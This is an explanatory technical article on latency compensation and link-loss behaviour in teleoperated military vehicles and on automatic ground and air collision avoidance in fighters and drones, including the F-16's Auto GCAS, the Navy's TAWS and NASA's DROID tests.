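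In work for the US Army, Brudnak used a model of the vehicle to produce such a view, so that operators could see the effect of their steering immediately. His paper, *Predictive Displays for High Latency Teleoperation*, reports a significant improvement over driving with the delay but without the display. Shifting the picture leaves gaps where the camera recorded nothing. Brudnak later added software to fill these gaps and steady the image, and tested that version in two experiments with 12 people each.

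A full vehicle model is hard to build and may be wrong. Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Predictor Based Framework in High-Speed Teleoperated Military UGVs*, tried a method that needs no model:

rate of change of prediction = last received rate + λ · (last received value − earlier prediction for that moment)

The predictor continues the latest trend and applies a correction whenever real data arrive. If the last message reports 10 m/s and a steady acceleration of 1 m/s², the predictor estimates 10.6 m/s after a delay of 0.6 seconds. The designer chooses λ, the strength of the correction. If λ is too large, the prediction swings back and forth because the correction also relies on old data. The second version averages the predicted heading with the heading from a simple steering model.

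In the experiment, 19 people drove a simulated HMMWV, a US military truck, along a winding 810 m track. Commands took about 0.3 seconds to reach the vehicle, and the view took about 0.6 seconds to reach the driver. The researchers asked the drivers to finish quickly and stay close to the centreline. The table combines the published averages for the more and less skilled drivers under constant delay, and converts the area between the vehicle's path and the centreline into an average distance from the centreline.

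| Measure | No delay | 0.9 s delay | Prediction without a model | Steering model added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 60.1 s | 63.4 s | 62.8 s | 61.8 s |
| Distance from centreline | 0.8 m | 1.7 m | 1.4 m | 1.2 m |
| Steering-wheel angle | 36.6° | 44.7° | 39.6° | 39.0° |

Zheng and colleagues calculated how much of the loss caused by the delay each version recovered. The version without a model recovered 15% of the lost time and 26% of the lost accuracy, and removed 60% of the extra steering effort. With the steering model, these shares rose to 47%, 47% and 68%. They calculated the shares for accuracy and steering effort on a logarithmic scale.

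The Automotive Research Center's *Improving Mobility through Latency Compensation in Teleoperated Ground Vehicles* states the benefit more loosely, as a reduction of "around 50% or more" in all three measures. But the finishing time fell by about 2.5%, because the delay had added only 3.3 seconds to it.

Varying the delay made no significant difference in this experiment, but the standard deviation of the delay was less than a tenth of its average. Some earlier studies with much larger variation did find a difference. The truck, network and track were simulated, no messages were lost, and the simulator drew a perfect picture from the predicted position. A real system would have to construct that picture from old camera images.

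The benefit of a predictive display depends on what it shows. In *Every Move You Make*, Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues (2026) had 24 beginners steer a simulated robot with a delay of 2.56 seconds, the minimum for a signal to travel to the Moon and back. Showing the robot's expected path shortened the task and reduced move-and-wait driving. Showing when each command would take effect had no measurable benefit. A band around the path, marking how far rough ground might push the robot off it, made the task feel less demanding but did not significantly improve performance.

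Prediction can't show the operator anything that happened after the camera recorded the image. If a person steps out from behind a truck a moment later, the display shows an empty road with the vehicle in the right place. The operator needs the same 27.5 m to stop as without the display. The prediction also goes wrong when the vehicle slides on mud, and the display may then show it following the steering perfectly. An onboard filter can detect the person and the slide as soon as its sensors do.

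### When the link fails completely

The vehicle first has to detect that the link has failed. If the control station sends commands only when the operator's input changes, the vehicle cannot distinguish a stick held still from a lost link. The station can instead send messages at fixed intervals, so that a long enough gap indicates a lost link. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s that waits 0.5 seconds before reacting travels another 5 m on its last command. A shorter wait would make it react to every brief dropout. The MIT vehicle's operators, for example, lost their video for up to 2 seconds at a time and kept driving.

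Designers of remotely driven cars often make stopping the default. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes one system in which the operator sends the path in pieces a few metres long, and the car stops at the end of a piece if the next has not arrived. Another system converts every steering and pedal command into a short path that ends in a standstill, so the car stops unless a new command arrives.

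A military vehicle has more options, and each depends on different equipment:

| Response | What the vehicle needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Working brakes and enough clear ground ahead | It becomes a stationary target |
| Continue | Self-driving software and a planned route | It may drive deeper into danger with nobody watching |
| Retrace the route | A record of its path and sensors facing backwards | Something may have blocked the way since |
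| Return to base (aircraft) | Its position, enough energy and a clear route | It may hit a hill or wire, or reveal the operator's location |
| Land | Suitable ground below | The enemy may capture it |

A hovering drone can also hold its position for a while, but its battery limits how long. A fixed-wing aircraft has to circle instead.

Stopping when the radio link is lost is safe on a test range, where nobody is shooting and an engineer can walk over to the vehicle. Under fire, a vehicle that stops in the open is an easy target, and a wounded passenger may die in it. In a narrow lane through a minefield, it also blocks everyone behind it. Someone may then have to recover it under fire.

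The best response depends on why the link failed. If a hill has blocked the signal, retracing the last 50 m will probably restore the link, because it worked there. If the radio has broken, moving will not restore the link, and the vehicle has to finish the route or return without the operator. A designer can let the operator choose a response in advance for each part of the route, such as stopping behind friendly lines and retracing on open ground. In every case, the onboard collision check should stay on, since it does not need the link.

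### Jamming

A jammer transmits radio noise strong enough to keep a receiver from picking out the signal. If the vehicle stops inside the jammed area, the link will not return until the jammer moves or switches off, so stopping is an especially poor default against an enemy who can jam.

Jamming may affect only one direction of the link, because the noise has to be strong at the receiver. The vehicle receives the commands and is often closer to the enemy, so the operator may lose control while still watching clear video. Jamming of the operator's receiver is harder for the vehicle to detect, because commands may keep arriving on time from an operator who can no longer see the video. The system that Witus and colleagues built made an emergency stop when the operator's commands and the video were out of step. A vehicle can apply the same principle by requiring every command to confirm that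 a recent picture has reached the operator.

Jamming is routine in the war in Ukraine. Forces there control some drones through an optical fibre that unwinds behind the aircraft. Radio jamming does not affect the fibre, but the fibre can snag or break, and it limits the drone's range. Another approach is to rely less on the operator, as the Khartiia corps did in a trial of its self-driving ground vehicle, but the trial does not show how often such vehicles survive jamming in combat. Jamming can also affect satellite navigation, which a vehicle may need to retrace its route or return.

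### Late commands and the return of control

A working link causes a different problem, because the operator responds late when the onboard computer intervenes. Suppose the computer swerves to the right to avoid a barrel. With the delays from the stopping example, the operator sees the swerve 0.3 seconds later, reacts after another second, and sends a command that arrives 0.2 seconds after that. Every command that reaches the vehicle in the first 1.5 seconds was therefore sent before the operator responded to the swerve.

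Some of these commands may be dangerous. For example, the operator may also have noticed the barrel and steered right. If that command arrives after the computer has finished its own swerve and returned control, the vehicle turns right a second time, perhaps into a ditch. After a brief loss of link, the radio may also deliver a queue of old commands all at once.

The vehicle can discard old commands if each one carries the time when the operator's station sent it. Zheng and colleagues included this time in their message design so that synchronised clocks at both ends could measure the delay, but their experiment did not test this measurement because the simulator supplied the delay values directly. A recent command may still be based on an old video frame, so it helps if each command also identifies the latest frame on the operator's screen. The vehicle can then ignore any command based on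 a frame from before the intervention.

The delay affects how long the computer should keep control. A latched system that holds its manoeuvre for one second would return control half a second before the operator's first informed command could arrive. In this example, the computer should keep control for at least 1.5 seconds, and longer if the delay increases. During that time it can brake or follow a clear path.

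Before a handover, the positions of the operator's controls also have to match what the vehicle is doing. If the vehicle's wheels point 20° right and the operator's steering wheel commands 10° left, an immediate handover would swing the wheels 30° to the left. The computer can wait until the two angles are close, or shift control to the operator gradually while the safety filter checks the combined command. After a full stop, it can also require the operator to release the accelerator and press it again, so that a pedal held down since before the stop does not set the vehicle moving.

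Each of these conditions makes the handover safer but slower. An operator under fire may need to move the vehicle immediately, so a designer might keep the check for old commands but skip the gradual handover once the vehicle has stopped.

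## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

A pilot who is unconscious or disoriented may respond too late or not at all, even without the radio delay that remote operators face. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when the pilot does not respond in time to avoid hitting the ground.

### One cycle of the calculation

A satellite receiver and an inertial unit, which senses accelerations and rotations, supply the aircraft's position and motion. Twelve times a second, the computer uses these data to predict the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began at that moment.

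According to Suplisson, the system recovers the aircraft by rolling it to wings level and pulling up at 5 g. At up to 90° of bank, it starts the roll and the pull together. Beyond 90°, the aircraft is partly upside down and a pull would take it towards the ground, so the system rolls first and starts to pull as the aircraft passes 90°. At low speed the wings cannot produce 5 g, so the system uses whatever g is available, down to 2 g.

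The computer then searches a stored map for the ground in a fan-shaped area around the predicted path. It sorts the map points into range bins, which are strips at increasing distances from the aircraft, and keeps only the highest point in each bin. This reduces a three-dimensional landscape to a profile of height against distance, which the computer can quickly compare with the recovery path.

Here is one comparison with invented numbers:

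| Range bin | Map heights in the bin | Height kept | Lowest point of recovery path | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 900, 950 and 1,020 ft | 1,020 ft | 2,000 ft | 980 ft |
| Middle | 1,100, 1,180 and 1,400 ft | 1,400 ft | 1,600 ft | 200 ft |
| Far | 1,050, 1,200 and 1,250 ft | 1,250 ft | 1,650 ft | 400 ft |

If the safety buffer is 150 feet, the computer does nothing yet, because the recovery path clears the ground by more than that in every bin. But an aircraft diving at 450 knots and 30° drops about 32 feet in each cycle of a twelfth of a second, and its recovery path sinks by roughly the same amount. The clearance in the middle bin falls to about 168 feet in the next cycle and 137 feet in the one after, which is below the buffer, so the recovery begins.

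As an automatic recovery approaches, two chevrons move in from the sides of the head-up display. They meet to form an X just before the aircraft starts to roll, and a loud tone sounds. The autopilot flies the recovery until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

### Passive sensors and a stored map

Some aircraft measure the ground ahead with a forward-looking radar. Auto GCAS has to work throughout the flight, and a radar that transmitted all that time could reveal the F-16's position to an enemy. The system instead uses a satellite receiver and an inertial unit, which transmit nothing, and its "scan" of the terrain takes place entirely in software.

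This choice makes the computer dependent on the accuracy of its map. Older military elevation data came from many surveys, some of them decades apart, and in places the heights were wrong by hundreds of feet. The F-16 uses data from a radar survey that the Space Shuttle Endeavour made in February 2000. The shuttle mapped about 80% of the Earth's surface in ten days with a single method, so the errors are more even. The version on the F-16 gives a height roughly every 90 metres.

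The shuttle's radar recorded the height of the first thing its signal hit, which was often a treetop or a roof. This suits Auto GCAS, because hitting a forest at 450 knots is as deadly as hitting a hillside, but it is a defect for geologists who need the height of the bare ground.

### Three requirements in order

The developers gave the system three requirements and ranked them:

1. Do no harm. The recovery must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
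2. Do not impede. The pilot must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation without interruption.
3. Avoid collision.

Shapiro defines these requirements more fully in *Point of Recovery*. Suplisson explains that preventing crashes ranks last because it depends on the other two requirements. A recovery based on bad data could fly a safe aircraft into a hill, and pilots who find the system a nuisance may turn it off. Turner, Lehmann and colleagues (2012) used the same ranking for mid-air collisions in *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft*. They would rather build partial protection that pilots accept than complete protection that they reject.

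The ranking decides what happens when two requirements conflict. For example, if the navigation data become too inaccurate, a monitor puts Auto GCAS on standby. This leaves the pilot without its protection, perhaps in cloud among mountains, but it prevents the computer from pulling the aircraft up into a slope that it wrongly locates half a mile away.

In a canyon, the second requirement conflicts with the third. Suppose an F-16 flies at 1,500 feet between a canyon floor at 1,000 feet and a rim at 2,000 feet. If the fan is wide enough to reach the rim, the highest point in each range bin is 2,000 feet. The profile then shows ground 500 feet above the aircraft, and the computer calls for a pull-up although the way ahead is clear. In early flight tests, this kept pilots from flying as low in canyons as they wanted.

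The developers added a check that recognises when a pilot is flying low on purpose and narrows the fan to the smallest usable strip. The strip contains mostly canyon floor, so the profile drops to about 1,000 feet and nuisance activations become rarer. But a pilot who drifts sideways towards the wall gets less protection, because the wall may lie outside the strip until the aircraft is very close. This trade-off is acceptable under the developers' ranking. When Suplisson wrote in 2015, Saab, which built a similar system for the Swedish Gripen fighter, was still looking for a way to avoid it.

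### The nuisance budget

To meet the second requirement, the Auto GCAS team had to determine when a pull-up is too early. They used time, whereas earlier efforts had used height above the ground. A fixed height works badly because 500 feet is ample in level flight but far too little in a steep dive.

From January to October 1997, test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California flew an F-16 towards the ground and started a recovery at their own limit of comfort. They began high and went lower on each run while they still felt comfortable. To make the runs comparable, they triggered an automatic roll and 5-g pull-up, the same manoeuvre that Auto GCAS uses in a dive, instead of flying the recovery by hand. After each run, the pilot rated his anxiety. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that the rating showed whether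 a pilot had started the recovery sooner or later than he meant to.

The researchers then calculated how much time had been left on each run before the 5-g pull-up would no longer have cleared the ground. The dividing line between a comfortable recovery and an urgent one was 1.5 seconds. If the computer acts with more time left than that, the pilot may feel that it has interrupted a normal manoeuvre, and if it acts after the time has run out, the aircraft hits the ground. Every automatic recovery therefore has to start within this 1.5-second window, called the nuisance budget.

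At 450 knots, or about 760 feet per second, an aircraft travels 1,140 feet (about 350 metres) in 1.5 seconds. In a 30° dive, half of that distance is height, so it loses 570 feet. The pull-up itself also takes height. One of the five g goes into holding the aircraft up against gravity, which leaves about four to bend its path. If the aircraft follows a circular arc and reaches 5 g at once, it loses:

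height = v² / (4g) · (1 − cos 30°)

Here v is the speed, 232 m/s, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The result is about 183 metres (600 feet). In this simplified case, with the wings already level, a recovery must start by 600 feet to avoid a crash, but is a nuisance if it starts above 1,170 feet.

The safety buffer has to fit within the same 1.5 seconds. In the 30° dive, that time equals 570 feet of height, which must cover errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted path. In a 5° dive over flat ground, it equals only about 100 feet. The older maps' errors of hundreds of feet would have exceeded that several times over.

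A late automatic pull-up disturbs pilots less than an early warning, which has to leave time for the pilot to hear it, understand it and react. The F-16's separate warning system assumes that the pilot will pull up at 4 g, which takes about 800 feet in the example. If the pilot needs 1.5 seconds to respond, the warning has to sound at about 1,370 feet, 200 feet above the point where test pilots still felt comfortable. An alert pilot would therefore hear many such warnings just before starting a pull-up that was already planned. An automatic system needs no reaction time, so it can wait until an alert pilot would already have acted.

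The 1.5-second limit comes from flight tests in which several test pilots flew planned dives in one type of aircraft. Lyons and colleagues found that pilots accept a recovery if it is both "aggressive and timely", meaning that it uses much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre and starts neither too early nor too late. They think the time limit is the same for all aircraft, because the aggressive manoeuvre already accounts for differences in performance. Suplisson is more cautious and would repeat the flight tests for each new type.

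### A recovery the pilot can ask for

The automatic manoeuvre in the 1997 tests came from the Pilot Activated Recovery System, which engineers had built to protect test pilots who became disoriented during low flights at night. When the pilot triggers it, the autopilot brings the aircraft from any attitude to wings level with the nose slightly high. Several test pilots used it for that purpose. The Air Force installed it alongside Auto GCAS on its newer F-16s, where its switch is near the top of the instrument panel.

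This recovery takes no account of terrain and would restore level flight even in front of a mountain, so it cannot replace Auto GCAS. It also requires pilots to notice that something is wrong with them, which the student who lost consciousness over Arizona in 2016 had no chance to do. He says in Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that his vision usually narrows gradually under high g, but that this time he had no such warning. He remembers starting the turn and then waking to his instructor's voice.

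### The Navy's warning system

The US Navy chose systems that warn the pilot but do not take control of the aircraft. The first, which entered service in 1997, used a radar altimeter that measured only the aircraft's height above the ground directly below. The system gave so many false warnings in some kinds of flight that pilots commonly switched it off before take-off. Its replacement, the Terrain Awareness Warning System (TAWS), added a stored map.

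TAWS predicts two recovery paths ten times a second. In the first, the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up at 5 g. In the second, it pulls 5 g at its present angle of bank, which turns it away from the terrain ahead. At low speed, both use a gentler pull. The system gives no warning as long as one path is clear. Once one path has been blocked for at least four predictions in a row and the other becomes blocked too, the system directs the pilot to fly the path that stayed clear longer. The pilot typically hears "Roll right!" or "Roll left!" and then "Pull up!", and sees an arrow on the head-up display.

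The second path reduces false warnings. For example, a pilot turning along a valley with a ridge ahead gets no warning while the turn still clears the ridge, even if it is too late to climb over it. The turning escapes in openGCAS also reduce false warnings, but Auto GCAS checks only the wings-level pull-up.

By October 2014, Navy F/A-18 crews had six documented saves with TAWS, according to Suplisson. The Naval Safety Center also found a statistically significant fall in this kind of accident among F/A-18s. The Pentagon working group had reported in February 2006 that decades of training and warnings had made no measurable difference to US fighters, but the Navy had not fitted TAWS to its older F/A-18s until 2005, so the data could hardly have shown its effect.

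In the 2010 fiscal year, the Pentagon offered both services money for an automatic system. The Navy planned an automatic version of TAWS but never tested it. The Super Hornet, the newer F/A-18, had had no accidents of this kind since 2004, and the programme office could not justify the cost of proving that software could safely take over the controls. The Super Hornet also has better displays and protection against spins, so TAWS may not be the only reason for its safety record.

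Saab's Gripen system combines pilot warnings with automatic recovery. Arrows on the displays and spoken instructions indicate which way to roll and pull, about 1.5 to 2.5 seconds before the computer would have to act. If the pilot does not respond, the autopilot flies the recovery.

### Thirty years from test aid to service

Auto GCAS began as an automatic pull-up that engineers added to an F-16 to protect test pilots from another automated system. In 1984, the Air Force was testing the aircraft's ability to aim and release bombs automatically during a 5-g turn 200 feet above the ground. The first version of the pull-up had no map and assumed the ground was flat, so the team flew over dry lake beds. A later version with a stored terrain map made 118 test flights between June 1991 and January 1993.

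The first save came in 1995, on the same test aircraft. An undetected fault made the bombing system start a 5-g barrel roll towards the ground from 500 feet. Auto GCAS began its recovery at 420 feet, with the aircraft at about 460 knots, diving at 13° and banked at 115°. The aircraft levelled out 290 feet above the ground. The pilot reacted half a second later than the computer. The engineers later calculated that, with this delay, the aircraft would have lost another 475 feet before levelling out, which would have put the lowest point of its recovery 185 feet below the surface.

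In this incident, Auto GCAS was the backup for a piece of software, and even a pilot who reacted quickly would have been too late.

The United States and Sweden then tested the system together. They used flights in 1997 to set the nuisance budget, and flights from July to November 1998 to test the system across the aircraft's full range of speeds and attitudes. The F-16 fleet still did not receive Auto GCAS for another 16 years.

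Part of the delay came from poor accident statistics. Shapiro writes that the programme stopped because of data on how often disoriented pilots flew into the ground. In 2003, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study behind the decision listed accidents without the hours flown, so nobody could calculate a rate. He added the flying hours and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react. He estimated that each dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft.

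A final test programme cost about $26 million and ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries. Shapiro reports that there were no failures. By December 2014, the Air Force had the system on its Block 40 and Block 50 F-16s, the versions with digital flight controls. By 2016, more than 600 aircraft carried it.

The F-35 followed in 2019, five years before the latest date in an earlier plan. Lockheed Martin expects more than 3,200 F-35s to carry the system eventually. Older F-16s were harder to equip because their flight controls are analogue, so engineers added digital processor cards to the existing flight control computer. Lockheed Martin expected these aircraft to get Auto GCAS in 2020, but the Air Force later moved the start to early 2022. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* shows that technicians at Holloman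 Air Force Base in New Mexico were still servicing F-16 components of the system in March 2026.

### The F-22's fixed floor

The F-22 has a simpler system with the same name. The pilot sets a minimum altitude above sea level, which engineers call the "line in the sky". When the aircraft is about to go below it, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force flew the first test mission in July 2013, according to the 412th Test Wing's *July 18, 2013*.

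The system uses a fixed minimum altitude, or floor, instead of comparing the aircraft's path with the terrain below. Over the sea, this works nearly as well as a map. Over mountains, a floor low enough to allow flight in the valleys is below the peaks, and a floor above the peaks prevents low flying. The F-16 and F-35 avoid this problem because their floor rises and falls with the ground.

In one case, the system prevented a crash over Alaska in June 2020. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* relays the account of the Air Force Safety Center, which investigates accidents. The pilot was flying in cloud and concentrating on a cockpit display. He let the aircraft roll to 135°, well past vertical, and its nose dropped as it gained speed. The system took over at 13,520 feet above sea level and about 600 mph. The aircraft was about 2,600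 feet above the ground when the recovery ended.

The pilot was awake and had working instruments. But the balance organs in the inner ear adapt to a slow, steady roll, so a pilot in cloud may feel upright while the aircraft is turning over. A warning to pull up could have made things worse, because pulling the stick back in a nearly inverted aircraft steepens the dive. The automatic recovery rolls the aircraft upright before pulling up.

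### How many aircraft it has saved

The most recent dated count of aircraft saved by the system is 12 F-16s and three F-22s, from The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (29 April 2022). The total may have risen since.

Other published counts are lower. Lockheed Martin's undated page gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, with no F-22s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. In 2021, a Lockheed Martin spokesperson counted 10 F-16s and 11 pilots. Each of these lists has one more pilot than aircraft, probably because one of the F-16s had two people on board. Some of the counts differ because the lists were made at different times.

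The organisations also disagree about what counts as a save. The Air Force Safety Center counts three for the F-22, while Lockheed Martin, following another Pentagon safety office, counts only the one over Alaska. In the weaker of the other two cases, in December 2016, an F-22 pilot over the Gulf of Mexico did not notice that he was descending at 9,400 feet per minute. An alert sounded at 1,540 feet, and he recovered after losing another 110 feet, without the computer taking control. At that rate of descent, he would have hit the water about ten seconds after the alert. He might or might not have noticed in time without it.

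The third F-22 case is stronger. In March 2021, a pilot practising dogfighting over the Pacific lost sight of the other aircraft and dived towards the sea while looking for it. The system took over at 4,520 feet, when the aircraft was flying at around 800 mph with its nose 42° down. The aircraft came within 1,730 feet of the water. Lockheed Martin could not run its usual analysis on any of the F-22 cases, because F-22s record too little data about the system.

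Even with good flight records, deciding that the system saved an F-16 requires a judgement about what would have happened without it. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes two such cases from 2020. Both pilots lost consciousness above 15,000 feet. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in January and about 4,000 feet in July. Both men woke during the pull-up and helped with it. The Safety Center concluded that they would have acted too late on their own. Investigators can calculate this quite precisely from the recorded flight path, but they have to assume that the pilot would have woken at the same moment without the sudden roll and 5-g pull.

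The Air Force did not leave Auto GCAS off a randomly chosen group of F-16s, so the best available comparison is with accidents from before the system was introduced. From 2000 to 2013, the Air Force lost 17 F-16s in accidents of the kind that Auto GCAS could prevent, or about 1.2 a year. At that rate, it would have lost about nine more between late 2014 and April 2022. The 12 saves credited to the system are in the same range, and with such small numbers the difference could be due to chance.

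This makes the count plausible, but the comparison is valid only if pilots flew about as many hours, in much the same way, in both periods. It also leaves out losses that the system failed to prevent, which a full assessment would have to include.

The Air Force Research Laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the fatal F-16 crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground. That figure comes from the test programme that ended in 2010. The developers sorted past F-16 accidents into nine categories, flew 48 test flights that covered them, and concluded that the system would have saved the aircraft in 98% of the accidents. Future accidents may differ, for instance if pilots take more risks because they have the system.

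### Avoiding other fighters

Fighters also collide with each other, mostly in training, when pilots deliberately fly close together at high speed. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS) applies the principles of Auto GCAS to prevent these collisions. Turner and colleagues, engineers at Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Research Laboratory, designed it for training only.

Training rules usually forbid pilots to come within 500 feet of each other. A system that kept aircraft 500 feet apart would interrupt pilots flying up to the limit. Auto ACAS therefore waits until a collision is imminent, and its manoeuvre should leave the aircraft less than 500 feet apart. It has no fixed trigger distance, because the time available depends on how fast the aircraft are closing. Two fighters approaching head-on at 450 knots each cover the last 500 feet between them in a third of a second.

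Unlike the ground, another aircraft can turn, so each fighter sends its predicted escape paths to the others over a radio datalink. The design provides nine escape manoeuvres. In seven, the aircraft changes its bank by up to 90° in either direction, or not at all, and pulls 5 g. In the eighth, it pushes its nose down, and in the ninth, it continues the pilot's current manoeuvre. The computer selects three that suit the situation. If two aircraft meet nearly head-on, for example, it rules out left turns so that both turn right.

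With three possible manoeuvres each, two aircraft have nine combinations and four aircraft have 81. Each computer scores all of them and picks the one that keeps the aircraft furthest apart, allowing for uncertainty in the predictions. The computers must all choose the same combination, or two aircraft could turn into each other. Radio messages take time to arrive, so a computer that changed its choice every cycle would always be responding to old information. The designers therefore let the computers choose new manoeuvres only at intervals.

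Each computer surrounds its chosen escape path with a cone that widens as the prediction becomes less certain. When the cones of two aircraft touch, both begin their manoeuvres. Most manoeuvres last two or three seconds, and the computer ends any still running after 4.5 seconds. If the cones already overlap deeply when the computer checks them, it does nothing, because the overlap suggests that the two computers have chosen badly matched manoeuvres, and the requirements rank not causing a collision above preventing one.

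The computer can also use radar or basic position messages to track an aircraft that does not have Auto ACAS. Its prediction is then less certain because it has to estimate what the other pilot intends to do. Auto ACAS switches off in close formation because the aircraft are supposed to be only a few feet apart.

A US-Swedish team first flew an early version in 2003, using a real F-16, a simulated drone and a virtual aircraft as targets. The system consistently prevented collisions, but the datalink sometimes failed, pilots disliked some of the manoeuvres, and it could not keep up when the aircraft changed direction quickly. The newer design was meant to correct these faults.

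A system that only prevents mid-air collisions could steer an aircraft away from another fighter and into the ground. By August 2016, the test squadron at Edwards was working on a combined version that accounts for terrain, the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS). Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, projects that the combined technology could save 34 aircraft and 25 pilots over 15 years, but no service record exists to check this forecast against.

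Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, describes the combined system as developed, but that does not mean it is in service on operational aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* says in its headline that the integrated system "remains near transition", meaning that it had not yet moved from research into service. All the credited saves were made by the ground systems.

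## Collision protection in drones and large aircraft

A fighter can escape most terrain with a single manoeuvre because it can pull up at 5 g and keep climbing. Transport aircraft, tankers, bombers and small drones climb much less steeply. Suplisson judged the F-16's pull-up unsuitable for heavy aircraft. In *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*, Gahan (2019) wrote that US bombers and transports still had no automatic system for avoiding ground collisions.

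Crews of large aircraft rely on warnings. The C-17 transport's terrain warning is based on the assumption that the pilot will climb straight ahead (Trombetta, 2016, *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*). The crew can silence it by setting its minimum clearance to zero. The Airbus A400M transport has a more detailed system that accounts for the flap setting and the position of the cargo door, but the pilot still has to fly the escape maneuver.

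### Climbing over a ridge or turning away

Suppose a small drone flies at 60 knots and climbs at 1,000 feet per minute. It gains about one foot of height for every six feet it travels, so to cross a ridge 300 feet above it, it must start climbing about 1,800 feet away. It can turn away much later. The radius of a level turn is:

radius = v² / (g · tan(bank angle))

At 60 knots and 40° of bank, the drone's turn radius is about 380 feet, which is the room it needs to turn parallel to the ridge. If the computer can command only a climb, it has to intervene about 14 seconds earlier than if it can also command a turn. These figures leave out wind, the safety buffer and the time the drone takes to bank.

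The advantage of turning shrinks as speed increases, because the turn radius grows with the square of the speed while the distance needed to climb grows only in proportion to it. At 190 knots and the same rate of climb, an aircraft needs about 5,800 feet to climb over the ridge and 3,800 feet to turn away.

Turning also adds work for the computer, which must check the ground on both sides as well as ahead. A small drone has less memory and processing power for this than a fighter.

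A crash usually does less harm when the aircraft has no crew. Suppose a crash would be 1,000 times as bad as a needless intervention. The computer should then intervene when the chance of a crash is above about one in 1,000. If crashing a cheap drone would be only ten times as bad as spoiling its task, the threshold rises to about one in 11, and the designer can let the drone fly closer to the ground before the computer acts. This higher threshold does not suit an expensive drone or one that flies over people. On a transport aircraft, a needless intervention can itself do harm, because a hard turn may injure people standing in the cargo hold.

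### NASA's test drone

NASA adapted the F-16's ground collision software for a model-sized aircraft called DROID, the Dryden Remotely Operated Integrated Drone. It weighed 58 pounds and had a wingspan of just under ten feet and an 11-horsepower engine. Chief engineer Jack Ryan wanted to show that the software would work on a hobby-grade drone as well as on a fighter, according to sUAS News' *Are These the DROIDs You're Looking For?* (2011). Gahan adds that DROID handled much like the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone with the same rate of climb. But the Reaper flies at 190 knots, so turning helps it less than it helped DROID.

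The software ran on an Android phone linked to the drone's autopilot. It predicted three escape manoeuvres, all at 60 knots:

- a straight climb with the wings level, at 1,000 feet per minute;
- a climbing turn to the left, banked at 40°, at 800 feet per minute;
- the same climbing turn to the right.

As in openGCAS, the software checked an area of ground that widened along each path. Wind pushes a slow, light aircraft far off its predicted path. NASA recommended including wind in the prediction if it could exceed 15% to 30% of the aircraft's speed, which is only 9 to 18 knots for an aircraft flying at 60 knots.

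The designers calculated the safety buffer from three possible errors:

buffer = N + √(D² + P²)

N is the error in the drone's measured position, D is the error in the terrain map, and P is the error in the predicted path. If these are 30, 40 and 30 feet, the buffer is 80 feet, compared with 100 feet if the designers had added the three errors together. The formula gives a smaller buffer because large map and path errors are unlikely to occur together if they are independent.

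Sorokowski, Skoog and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Small UAV Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design Considerations* that a few simple flight tests could replace a full simulation of the aircraft. Gahan quotes this recommendation but was less confident in simple models, because DROID did not always follow its predicted path closely. The drone's off-the-shelf autopilot flew the escapes with different control rules from those in the prediction, which he considered a potentially large source of error.

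The final test flights took place in May 2012 over mountains near Edwards Air Force Base. Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA Successfully Test Auto GCAS on Small UAVs* (2012) reports that the system consistently turned or pulled the drone away from the terrain. A photograph in NASA's *DROID* (2012) shows the drone making a hard climbing turn to the right to avoid a rocky ridge.

The last two flights included five automatic fly-ups and ridge crossings, according to Air Cache (2012). The link to the ground station failed many times just as the drone needed to avoid the mountain, but the recoveries still worked because the phone was on board. Flying at real mountains made this a demanding test, but there were few flights, and NASA's published summary gives no rate of needless interventions.

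### Fitting the world's terrain on a phone

The original terrain data took up about 400 gigabytes, too much for the phone to hold, so NASA's engineers compressed it more than 2,000-fold, to about 170 megabytes. They used a detailed national survey for the United States and the Space Shuttle's radar survey for other regions.

The original map stores a height for every point on a grid. The engineers replaced blocks of these points with flat, sloping tiles. Each tile is stored as three numbers: the height at one corner and the slopes to the east and north. A block of 10 by 10 points shrinks from 100 numbers to three. One large tile can cover a broad plain, while rugged ground needs many small ones.

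The engineers fitted each tile to the heights beneath it by linear regression, which finds the plane with the smallest overall error. The plane runs through the middle of the data, so some peaks rise above it. The engineers therefore set a target for the error, and the safety buffer has to cover the remaining error.

A later version can compress a 22-megabyte map to 4.4 kilobytes, a ratio of 5,000 to one, according to Tech Briefs' *Creating the Future*. For heavy aircraft, Trombetta used the original, uncompressed heights because compression adds errors and a larger aircraft can carry more memory.

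### Waiting for the last escape path

NASA's engineers called their trigger rule "last man standing". As in openGCAS, the computer waits until terrain blocks the last escape path, then flies that path.

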